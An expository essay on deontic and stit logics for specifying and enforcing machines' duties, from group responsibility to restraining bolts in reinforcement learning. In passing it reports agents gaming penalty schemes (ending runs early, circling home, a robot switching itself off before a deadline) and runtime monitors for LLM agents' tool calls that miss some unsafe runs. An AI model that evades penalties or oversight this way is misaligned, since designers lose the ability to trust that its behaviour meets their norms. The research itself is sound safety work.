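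It might still seem that a sufficiently complicated statement about the robot and the nurse individually could say whether they acted well as a pair. Hein Duijf, Allard Tamminga and Frederik Van De Putte proved that no such statement exists in one widely used language. The language contains:

- atomic sentences, "not" and "and"
- □, for what is settled
- an operator for what each individual sees to
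- for each individual, a sentence meaning that this agent's action is admissible, so no alternative strongly dominates it

This is enough to express individual abilities and duties. But for any group with at least two members, no sentence of the language is equivalent to "the group performs an admissible group action". This remains true even if the equivalence only has to hold under certain background laws, provided the laws are consistent and stated in the same language.

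A small example shows the idea behind the proof. In the first situation, the robot and the nurse each have only one choice, and the outcome is ideal. In the second, each can go left or right, and the outcome is ideal only if they go the same way. They actually go different ways. Suppose the atomic sentences do not describe the directions or the outcome, and have the same truth values throughout both situations. Each agent's action is admissible in both situations, since neither left nor right dominates the other. Every sentence about individuals then has the same truth value in both, but the pair acts admissibly only in the first. The general proof starts from any model where the background laws hold and duplicates everyone's actions in a similar way.

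The theorem is consistent with the view that facts about groups consist of facts about individuals. In its models, groups are just sets of individuals, and Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte accept that a richer individual language might allow a translation. For the group of all agents, adding one atomic sentence, "the outcome is ideal", is enough, because in their models that group acts admissibly exactly when the sentence is true. This doesn't always work for smaller groups, because whether their actions are admissible depends on how the alternatives would turn out under each choice outsiders might make.

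### Groups with different interests

So far, everyone's duties have come from the same ranking of outcomes. Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga's *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008) drops this assumption and studies statements of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that A". It treats a group's interest as the average of its members' utilities.

Suppose two wards each have a robot, and each robot can share a charging station or occupy it all day. The first number in each cell is the value for ward 1 and the second is the value for ward 2:

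| | Robot 2 shares | Robot 2 occupies |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Robot 1 occupies | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Horty's single ranking could not represent. In the interest of ward 1, robot 1 ought to occupy the station, because the value for ward 1 is then 4 rather than 3 if robot 2 shares, and 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't. In the interest of both wards, robot 1 ought to share, because the average is then 3 rather than 2 if robot 2 shares, and 2 rather than 1 if it doesn't, and the pair of robots ought to see to it that both share. Robot 1's duty to its own ward therefore conflicts with a duty of a group it belongs to, which was impossible with a single ranking.

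Kooi and Tamminga show that a single group cannot face a conflict when only one interest counts. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for the conflicts that can arise with two groups or two interests. Bob's position between Angela and Charlotte is an example with two groups and one interest. A hospital can use the logic to identify a conflict over the charging station, but it still has to decide which interest its robots should serve.

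### When a group fails and nobody is at fault

A responsibility void is a case where a group is responsible for something but none of its members is. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, examine voids in collective decisions. For example, suppose a hospital committee approves a drug only if it is effective, safe and affordable, and votes on each criterion separately:

| Member | Effective? | Safe? | Affordable? | Thinks the committee should approve it? |
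|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee can approve a drug even though every member thinks it should be rejected. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and they disagree about whether it creates a responsibility void. A member could have blocked the drug by voting untruthfully, which complicates the question.

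Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a decision procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only by allowing responsibility to fragment. Different people are then responsible for different features of the outcome.

Voids can also arise without a vote. *Logics of individual and collective intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) defines a basic form of responsibility in which a group is responsible for A if A is true and the choices of everyone outside the group did not guarantee it. In its example, a plant survives only if exactly one of two people waters it. If neither does, both are individually responsible for its death, because either could have saved it by watering.

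In the lifting example, by contrast, if the robot and the nurse both wait, the patient doesn't move up the bed safely. The pair is responsible for this, but neither member is individually responsible, because the other's waiting already guaranteed it.

A closed plan would remove this void, because if the pair failed to lift, at least one of them would have broken a member obligation. Duijf's *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* adds the condition that we can hold an agent responsible only if it knew how to fulfil its duty. A group has this know-how when it is common knowledge that some division of tasks will work and that each member knows how to do their part. If they all knowingly do their parts, the group succeeds without further communication. So if a group with this know-how fails, at least one member knew how to do their part and did not knowingly do it. If the group lacks the know-how,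 the group itself has an excuse, and there may be no collective responsibility to explain.

This seems a good account of the moment of action. But a group shouldn't be able to avoid blame by never discussing what to do, just as Adams could not escape blame for missing lunch by staying at home until it was too late. Tamminga and Hindriks quote Virginia Held's view that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide how to act. On the ward, the earlier fault may lie with a manager who put a robot and a nurse on the same shift without a lifting procedure.

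### The cost of reasoning about groups

Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that group stit with three or more agents is undecidable, which means no program can work out, for every set of rules for a team, whether the team could satisfy them all. The logic also has no complete finite set of axioms. Both results hold even before we add any duties.

The undecidability of group stit is related to that of S5 × S5 × S5, the logic of three-dimensional grids. We can picture three agents' choices as such a grid, with one dimension per agent. An operator for a single agent fixes that agent's choice and lets the other two vary. An operator for a pair fixes two choices and lets only the third vary, as the operators of S5 × S5 × S5 do. Individual stit has no operators for pairs, so it remains decidable.

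Despite the theorem, a team of software agents can use group stit to reason about a particular situation. If we have a finite list of everyone's choices and know what each combination leads to, a program can check any formula by going through the combinations. This can be slow, since ten agents with four choices each have 1,048,576 combinations. The theorem matters when the designer wants to know what follows from the rules in every possible situation, with no limit on the number of choices.

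Several restricted logics avoid undecidability:

| Logic | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual stit | What each agent sees to and can see to | What groups see to |
| Lorini and Schwarzentruber's fragment of group stit | What groups see to and can see to | Stit operators inside other stit operators |
| Coalition logic | What groups can guarantee at the next state | What groups actually do |

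Lorini and Schwarzentruber's fragment is NP-complete, like ordinary propositional logic. Stit can express coalition logic once we add the temporal operator X. Herzig and colleagues explain that "group C can make A true at the next state" becomes ◇[C cstit: X A]. Because coalition logic always uses these three operators together, it can't separate a group's ability from its action.

None of the three logics has an operator for duty, but in the fragment we can express some duties of the team as a whole. Let N be the group of all agents, and let I mean that the outcome is ideal. If the agents' choices together determine the outcome, two formulas are enough:

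- ◇[N cstit: I]: the team can secure an ideal outcome.
- ¬◇[N cstit: I ∧ ¬A]: the team cannot secure an ideal outcome without A.

Together they mean that the team ought to see to it that A, as long as A contains no stit operators. A designer can therefore use an ordinary NP procedure to check whether a list of such duties is consistent. For the duties of smaller groups within the team, the designer still has to compare each group's choices against everything the other agents might do.

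## How can a designer state a machine's duties and check that it has them?

A designer with a consistent list of duties still has to check whether a particular machine has them. One way is to use a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true in a model of a system. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, developed the first model checker for Horty's dominance ought and applied it to self-driving cars.

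### Driving rules in stit

The rules came from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If C means "α hits the car ahead", there are two ways to write it:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬C]: α ought to see to it that it doesn't hit the car ahead.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: C]]: α ought to see to it that it doesn't deliberatively see to hitting the car ahead.

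If a crash is unavoidable, the duty not to hit the car lapses, because the dominance ought implies ability. Over a long drive, this duty hardly ever applies, since no choice now can rule out a later crash. The duty not to see to a crash is too easy to fulfil, because a car that tailgates at high speed fulfils it as long as there is some chance of not crashing.

Another rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this as a duty for a car α to see to it that either α stays put or everyone else gives way. If α is sliding on a wet road and can't stay put, it then ought to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced the formula with "if α does not have right of way, α does not proceed". This is equivalent to "α has right of way or α does not proceed", so the sliding car still has the same duty. An explicit exception for cars that cannot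 stop would work better.

Formalising the rules also exposed a gap in RSS, which makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve the car itself. Suppose α can cause an accident between two other cars by braking repeatedly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing α to refrain from refraining from causing the accident. In stit, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so under this interpretation RSS allows α to see to it that the accident happens. The gap is real, but dstit covers few of the cases that matter, because it requires an action to guarantee its result, and braking rarely guarantees a crash further back.

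Theorem provers can help before there is a machine to check. For example, *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses the prover Hyper to test whether a set of norms is consistent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect provers, which derive duties from other duties, to complement model checkers.

### How weights become duties

The model checker needs a model of the car's controller, made of states, actions and a numerical weight for each transition. Unrolling this model gives a stit tree, and the weights along a history determine its value. The checker then works in two steps:

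1. For each available action, find the lowest and highest values of the histories that could follow. Discard the action if another action's lowest value is above its highest.
2. Use an ordinary temporal-logic checker to test whether the formula is true on every history that could follow each remaining action.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Except where the car had safely given up on joining, it had no duty to avoid a collision at the next step, because another car might hit it whatever it did. When they added a second driver to the model and gave yielding a high weight, the car had this duty at one point in the manoeuvre. With different weights, not yielding became optimal, the duty disappeared, and the car was permitted to ensure that it did not drive defensively.

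The checker establishes that the car has a duty, but not that the car fulfils it. A controller that always takes optimal actions fulfils all its duties, but a badly trained controller may not.

### Duties with probabilities

Comparing only the best and worst cases ignores how likely they are. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) therefore use Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), a probabilistic stit logic they first presented in 2022. EAU describes results with formulas from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≥0.9[F A] means that A eventually happens with probability at least 0.9, where P stands for probability, not permission. The whole formula is about all the histories that could follow from a moment, and the part in square brackets is true or false on each of them.

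Suppose the care robot's policy is to take the lift, which stalls one time in ten. Then "the medicine arrives by noon with probability at least 0.9" is true at 11:00. The robot can guarantee this probability even though it can't guarantee the delivery. PCTL therefore avoids the problem of realistic models leaving a robot with almost no duties.

To apply EAU to a Markov decision process (MDP), we unroll it into a tree as before, so that each available action becomes a choice. The value of a history is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The expected value of a choice K is:

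Q(K) = the sum, over each moment m′ that could come next, of Pr(m′) × the highest Q of any choice at m′

At the end of a finite tree, a choice's Q is the average value of its histories, weighted by their probabilities. An agent α has an expected ought, written ⊙E[α cstit: A], when every choice with the highest Q guarantees A. The choices with the highest Q correspond exactly to the optimal actions in the original MDP.

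Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with a small model. At moment m the agent chooses between K1 and K2. K1 leads for certain to m′, where the agent chooses again.

| Moment | Choice | Possible histories | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | K1 | h1, h2, h3 | 7.0 |
| m | K2 | h4, h5 | 7.5 |
| m′ | K3 | h1 | 7.0 |
| m′ | K4 | h2, h3 | 6.8 |

K1 is worth 1.0 × 7.0 = 7.0, because the better choice at m′ is K3. K2 is therefore the only optimal choice at m. A sentence B is true on both h4 and h5, so the agent ought to see to it that B.

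Suppose that h1 is worth 10 instead of 7, and that A is true only on h1. K3 and K1 are then both worth 10, so K1 is optimal at m. But after K1 the agent could still choose K4 at m′, so K1 doesn't guarantee A, and there is no expected ought to see to it that A. Under EAU's strategic ought, which adapts Horty's, an agent ought to see to it that A when every optimal policy guarantees A. The only optimal policy here is K1 followed by K3, so the agent strategically ought to see to it that A.

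Even the expected ought assumes that the agent will choose well later, because Q uses the best choice at each later moment. Under EAU, Professor Procrastinate therefore ought to accept the review, as possibilists hold. This calculation is unreliable for a robot that often fails at the later step.

### The delivery drone

The main example in the 2024 study is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small grid. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind blows the drone in one of the other directions. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so its best policy is the shortest route, which goes over a playground. The designers want it to have this strategic duty:

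⊙E[α s-stit: P≥0.75[¬F playground]]

In other words, the drone ought to follow a policy that avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75. No policy can do better than 0.998, so a duty to avoid the playground for certain would be impossible to fulfil. The 0.75 is only an illustration, and most parents would consider it too low. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend setting the threshold with a risk analysis.

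To check such a duty, their program computes an optimal policy, removes every action that the policy doesn't use, and passes the rest to Storm, an existing PCTL checker. They tested it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Each duty check they list took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. If several policies are optimal, the program picks one, so it could report a duty that the agent doesn't have, for example if two routes are equally good and only one of them avoids the playground.

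When the optimal policy breaks the desired rule, another algorithm changes the policy and leaves the reward alone. It calculates how small changes in the probability of each action would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways to use this information:

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
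| Original optimal policy | Near 0 | 142 |
| Best compliant mixture of the safest policy and the original | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Improve safety and reward at the same time | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Improve safety when below 0.75, otherwise improve reward | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method keeps the most reward because it doesn't give up any for more safety than the duty requires. Its policies move back and forth across the threshold, so the designer has to stop at one that complies.

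They also tested the alternating method in 24 random grids where the agent had to discover the rewards. A filter blocked forbidden actions during training. Agents that learned behind this filter only to increase their reward would have complied less than 20% of the time without the filter. The alternating method raised the average to just below the required 75%.

It is also harder to tell when an agent has broken a duty about probabilities. In another test, the drone has a duty to give itself at least a 70% chance of reaching a checkpoint at the next step. If it ends up to the north instead, it acquires a contrary-to-duty obligation to head back. But the drone may have made the right move and then been blown north by the wind. In that case it gave itself the required chance and broke no duty, so the obligation to head back, though sensible, is a response to bad luck rather than to a violation.

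### Improving a policy within a norm

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start with a policy that satisfies a PCTL formula and look for better ones. At each state, their algorithm keeps only the actions that leave a high enough probability of success, and switches to the one with the highest expected reward if that is an improvement. They prove that it ends at a local optimum, where no change of action at a single state would increase the reward without breaking the norm. The algorithm may still miss a much better policy that requires changes at several states at once.

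In one model with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Choosing a random permitted action some of the time can help it find a better policy. A harder norm in the same model required reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. With the best setting, the algorithm found the global optimum for that norm in 42 of 100 runs.

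The proof also has a gap. The algorithm tests an action by assuming that the agent takes it once and then returns to its old policy. Suppose the care robot must deliver a dose with probability at least 0.5, and receives a reward for each step it spends in the pharmacy. Its current policy is to set off at once, which always succeeds. Waiting one step before setting off also always succeeds and brings more reward, so the algorithm switches the policy to waiting. But a policy assigns one action to each state, so the robot now waits at every step and never delivers the dose. Checking the whole new policy from the starting state before accepting a change would close the gap.

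### Does the reward decide what is right?

In EAU, a machine's duties depend on its reward. With the rewards from the ward example, the care robot ought to stay on its charger, and a model checker would confirm this. The check can't show that the duty is right, but it is useful to a designer who already has a view about what the robot ought to do, because a surprising duty is a sign that something is wrong with the reward.

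The difficulty is clearer with the drone, whose optimal policy nearly always crosses the playground. By EAU's definition, the drone therefore has no duty to avoid the playground. Changing its policy doesn't create that duty, because the reward stays the same. The updated drone does what its designers want, but it no longer acts optimally, so under EAU it fails to meet its obligations.

Makarova and Abbas reply by separating the mission from the norm. They imagine a care robot that is rewarded for quickly finishing three tasks, which are reminding someone to take their medicine, helping them shower and making breakfast. The household expects breakfast to come after the shower on most days, and medicine to come after breakfast except on fasting days. The explicit reward covers only the mission. The norm has a separate, implicit reward, which the robot maximises to fulfil the norm. The robot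 then looks for the policy that is best for the mission among those that are best for the norm.

This is a sensible way to design a robot, but the implicit reward may not exist. Suppose one drone policy avoids the playground 99.8% of the time and another never avoids it. A drone that picks between them at random, choosing the first 80% of the time, avoids the playground about 80% of the time. This mixed policy complies with the 75% norm, so it would have to be optimal under the implicit reward. But its expected reward is a weighted average of the other two policies' expected rewards, so it can be optimal only if the second policy, which violates the norm, is optimal too. No reward therefore makes exactly the compliant policies optimal. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies without random choices, so this argument doesn't apply directly to their algorithm, but the drone study allows random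 choices.

They also note that some requirements in linear temporal logic can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state, and they suspect that the same is true of PCTL. We would then have to assign values to whole histories, which requires a logical description of the good ones, and that description is the norm we started with. They accept that this circularity seems to make a separate utility for norms unnecessary. That seems right, since the norm has to come from people and the formula records it.

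### Explicit rules for language-model agents

Designers of agents built on large language models usually have no small MDP to check, so they write rules about tool calls, the requests through which an agent acts on other software. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that expresses such rules in temporal logic on finite traces. For example, "no refund before a policy check" becomes (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. ContrAgent turns each rule into a small automaton and blocks any tool call that would make a violation permanent. If a rule requires a confirmation "eventually" after each refund, no single call can break it. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it.

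Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No written procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But in a replay of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, the same rules caught only about 75%, mainly because no rule covered the others. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

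In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check each tool call while the model is generating it, and have the model try again if the call would break a rule. In retail and airline tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed more tasks.

Some dangers build up before any single action breaks a rule, as when a household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a probabilistic model from records of an agent's behaviour and uses PCTL to estimate the agent's chance of staying safe. When that chance falls too low, it prompts the agent again. In household tasks, this method reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the original task completion.

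These systems mostly enforce temporal rules without explicitly representing duties. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the security chief by a deadline, and the system raises an alert if the agent misses it. The paper demonstrates a prototype with examples but doesn't measure how much the prototype improves an agent's behaviour.

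People still have to get the rules right. *Soteria* (2026), which describes another system for enforcing rules on tool calls, reports that an audit of its results found some policies encoded wrongly and others left out. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model drafted rules in the proof language Lean and people corrected them, giving 45 rules for 43 tools. Two of these rules were stricter than the policy they were meant to express.

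Checking that an agent follows a correct rule also requires a record of the events the rule mentions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues applied temporal rules to existing collections of agent runs in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), and found that the collections rarely include approvals and never include times. Without a record of approvals, a monitor for "no refund without approval" would flag every refund, including approved ones.

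## How can norms be imposed on an agent that learns from rewards?

An agent trained only on rewards will break a rule whenever doing so earns more reward. One remedy is to leave the training unchanged and filter the trained agent's actions. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues first presented such a filter, called a normative supervisor, in 2021 and describe it in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies* (2022).

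### Filtering one action at a time

The supervisor stands between the agent's picture of its surroundings and its learned policy. At each step:

1. It translates the current state and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another.
2. A theorem prover works out which of the available actions are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
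4. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each action is obligatory, and counts the rules that would then apply minus the rules that would be defeated. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are briefly "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Since Pac-Man's actions are only directions, the supervisor also needs rules that define when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is close enough to the cell to the north.

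Over 1,000 games, the supervisor cut the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043. Pac-Man still won about 91% of its games, although its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210. The designers could also change the norms without retraining the agent, and they could see in the supervisor's log which norm the agent broke each time.

Almost all the remaining violations happened in the same kind of trap. Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts and might eat one whether it moved or stood still. Every step into the corridor had been permitted. A care robot with a deadline can get trapped the same way. If it must leave the pharmacy by 11:10 to deliver medicine by noon, a supervisor that checks only the next action will let it wait past 11:10, because no violation occurs until noon.

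A designer can try to forbid the situations that lead to traps. When Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man from eating power pellets, it ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. This was partly because the policy had been trained without the supervisor that filtered its moves. If the supervisor blocked the policy's first choice and the second choice was to stand still, Pac-Man could stand there until a ghost caught it. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that it might be better to learn the task and the norms together.

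### Putting a price on violations

The normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the rewards instead of the actions. It adapts a 2019 technique by De Giacomo and colleagues, who named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. For the care robot's duty to deliver an ordered dose before noon, it would work like this:

1. **Violation specification.** The designer writes F(order ∧ (¬delivery U noon)), where "delivery" means that the robot itself has brought the dose.
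2. **Automaton.** A program turns the formula into a finite automaton, which moves between a few states according to what is true at each step. This one needs three states: no duty, duty open, and violated. An order opens the duty, a delivery closes it, and noon turns an open duty into a violation.
3. **Extended state space.** Each state of the Markov decision process (MDP) is paired with a state of the automaton. "In the pharmacy at 11:30" becomes two states, one with an open duty and one without.
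4. **Penalty.** When the automaton reaches "violated", the robot loses r points.
5. **Reset.** The automaton returns to "no duty", ready for the next order.

The state space has to be extended because rewards in an MDP can't depend on the past unless the state records it. The penalty serves the same role as Anderson's violation constant but has a numerical value.

The reset is necessary because a formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true. Without it, an agent that had broken a rule once would gain nothing by keeping it the next time. For a maintenance duty, the automaton goes back to the state it was in just before the violation, so each further step with the radio off brings another penalty. But if the radio is already off when the order comes in, that state is "no duty", and the robot can leave the radio off until noon after a single penalty. Sending the automaton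 to "duty open" in such cases would close this loophole.

We can see what the penalty buys by adding it to the original ward example, in which the corridor was worth 7, the lift 8 and staying on the charger 9. The lift stalls one time in ten, and a robot on its charger never makes the delivery itself. Ignoring discounting, the new values are:

- corridor: 7
- lift: 8 − 0.1r
- charger: 9 − r

When r is below about 1.1, the robot stays on its charger. Between 1.1 and 10, it takes the lift, and above 10 it takes the corridor, which guarantees the delivery. A penalty that is too small can therefore lead the robot to accept a one-in-ten risk of breaking its duty to deliver.

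### Why not reward compliance?

The 2019 bolt gives the agent a reward whenever a formula is satisfied. For a norm, the natural formula describes compliance, such as "always, if at a tree, do not take wood". But this formula is also satisfied when the agent is not at a tree, so the agent earns the reward at every step in which it does not violate the norm, and it earns more in a longer run.

Neufeld and colleagues show this with a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant gets 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for unloading one at the market. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Taking wood is forbidden. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack it, and it has three policies to choose from. It can obey the rule and sell only ore, it can sell both ore and wood, or it can keep trying in vain to escape from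 the bandits until its injuries end the run. Working out their formulas gives these values:

| Policy | No bolt | Reward of r for each compliant step | Penalty of r for each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only ore | 75.4 | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Sells ore and wood | 143.0 | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| Stays with the bandits | −10.3 | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

With rewards for compliance, obeying beats taking the wood only if r is above 103.1, and beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r satisfies both conditions. With penalties, any r above 103.1 works.

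The reward column assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward by taking the wood. Under the 2019 bolt's definition, the formula would stay false after that, and any r between about 22 and 60 would make the merchant obey. But a merchant that had taken wood once would have no reason to leave the next tree alone. A designer who wants every violation to count needs a reset, and then faces the problem in the table.

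Penalties can also cause delay. In a later experiment with the same merchant, the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With only a penalty for entering such areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. An agent can also avoid a penalty by ending its run before the deadline, like a robot that switches itself off at 11:30.

### Working out the penalties from an order of priority

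In 2024 the designers chose the penalties by trial and error. The ordered version that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2025 computes them from a ranking of the norms. It treats each norm as a separate objective, with a value function that assigns −1 to each violation. Maximising this value therefore minimises the expected number of violations, discounted so that later ones count for less. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for every norm at once minimises this discounted count for each norm.

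Discounting affects what the theorem guarantees. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, two violations ten steps from now together count as about 0.70 of one violation now. A policy that minimises the discounted count may therefore break a norm more often than necessary if the violations come later.

If two norms conflict, no policy is best for both. The designer then ranks the norms, and the method looks for a policy in stages. From all the policies it keeps those that are best for the top norm, from these it keeps those that are best for the second norm, and so on. The agent's ordinary task comes last. Two computations then give the penalties:

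1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds all the policies that would be best under some set of penalties.
2. A linear program finds the smallest penalties that make the chosen policy better than all the others.

In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The method set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these penalties, the merchant went through the one unavoidable dangerous area but stayed out of a second, even though the route through it offered more resources.

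Surprisingly, the sunset norm has the higher priority but the smaller penalty. Entering the first dangerous area carries a larger penalty than missing sunset, so the merchant's earnings at the market must make up the difference. The penalties are set for these particular earnings. If market prices fell, the merchant might go back to circling its home, and the designer would then have to compute the penalties again. Computing them for these two norms on a small map took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and just under 256 GB of memory.

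A second test used a contrary-to-duty obligation: a merchant that is attacked in a dangerous area must give up its goods to the bandits. The computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for not giving up the goods, a little over half of the 5 and 120 that the designers had picked by hand in 2024. When the merchant was forced through the first dangerous area, it gave up its goods and then avoided the second.

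Because each norm has its own value function, the designer can also switch a norm off without retraining the agent from scratch. In a third test, a permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant left the first tree alone but took wood from the second. This shortcut may not find the best policy for the new norms, because the stored values are still based on the agent following the old policy after its next action.

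### Pac-Man with neural networks

The merchant's learning algorithm stores a separate value for every action in every state, which is impossible in a large environment. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues therefore combined restraining bolts with two methods that use neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how good each action is, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The networks received 83 facts about the game, along with the current state of each automaton.

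The new maze was smaller, with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Besides the vegan norm, the study used a "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The two conflict, and the hungry norm had priority. A third norm required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost. For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. The final results are averages over 20 separately trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games:

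| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Hungry norm broken, per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| Vegan, hungry and lost turn | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
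| Vegan, hungry and lost turn | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan norm alone lowered Pac-Man's score by 621 points with DQN and 660 with PPO. The 3.7 ghosts he had been eating were worth about 740 points, but he made up some of that loss by winning more games.

When the vegan and hungry norms conflict, the ideal is to eat exactly one ghost, early in the game. PPO came close to this, but DQN did not. DQN broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In at least half of the games it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100, the deadline for eating a ghost. This suggests that DQN often incurred neither penalty because it held back or died early.

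The comparison is not quite fair to DQN, because the penalties for these conflicting norms came from a search that used PPO. But DQN had also done worse in preliminary runs with fixed penalties, so the choice of penalties is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DQN improved greatly with the third norm and a new set of penalties, which shows how sensitive the results are to the penalty values.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game. It learned the vegan norm, eating only 0.0009 ghosts per game, but training failed when they combined the vegan and hungry norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity, which makes the connection hard to learn.

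### The car that never leaves the garage

The 2026 study also dropped the strict ranking of priorities used in 2025. Suppose a self-driving car's highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, which the car can avoid entirely by staying in the garage. Under a strict ranking, no benefit to a lower priority can make up for even the smallest increase in that risk, so the car never leaves.

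Neufeld and colleagues replace the ranking with a score for whole policies. It adds up:

- the average reward, as a share of the highest possible reward
- for each norm, b^w × the share of possible violations that the agent avoided

Here w is the norm's rank, higher for more important norms, and b is a number the designer chooses. A very large b restores the strict ranking. With a smaller b, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. The study used b = 10. For one set of norms, raising b made Pac-Man only slightly better at keeping the most important norm and much worse at keeping the other.

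This gets the car to leave the garage, but it also commits the designer to a level of risk. Suppose a trip has a reward of 1 and staying parked has a reward of 0. The only norm is to avoid collisions, and it has rank 1. If the chance of a collision is p, driving scores 1 + b(1 − p) and parking scores b, so the car drives whenever p is below 1/b. With b = 10, it would drive at any risk below one in ten per trip, which is far too high. To limit the risk to one in a million, b would have to be a million. A probability threshold in the norm itself, like the one for the drone and the playground, at least makes the accepted risk explicit.

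### Repairing a policy by planning

Restraining bolts need millions of training steps. Adam and Eiter's "policy fixes" (2025) instead start with a trained policy and change as few of its decisions as possible. Neufeld and colleagues describe the method as treating this as a planning problem in answer-set programming, where a designer states the problem as logical rules and a solver finds solutions. Planning should help with traps that a step-by-step filter misses. However, the designer has to supply an abstract model of the environment, and the method covers only maintenance duties. A later system, OFTEN-DEEPRL, builds such repairs into agents with neural networks.

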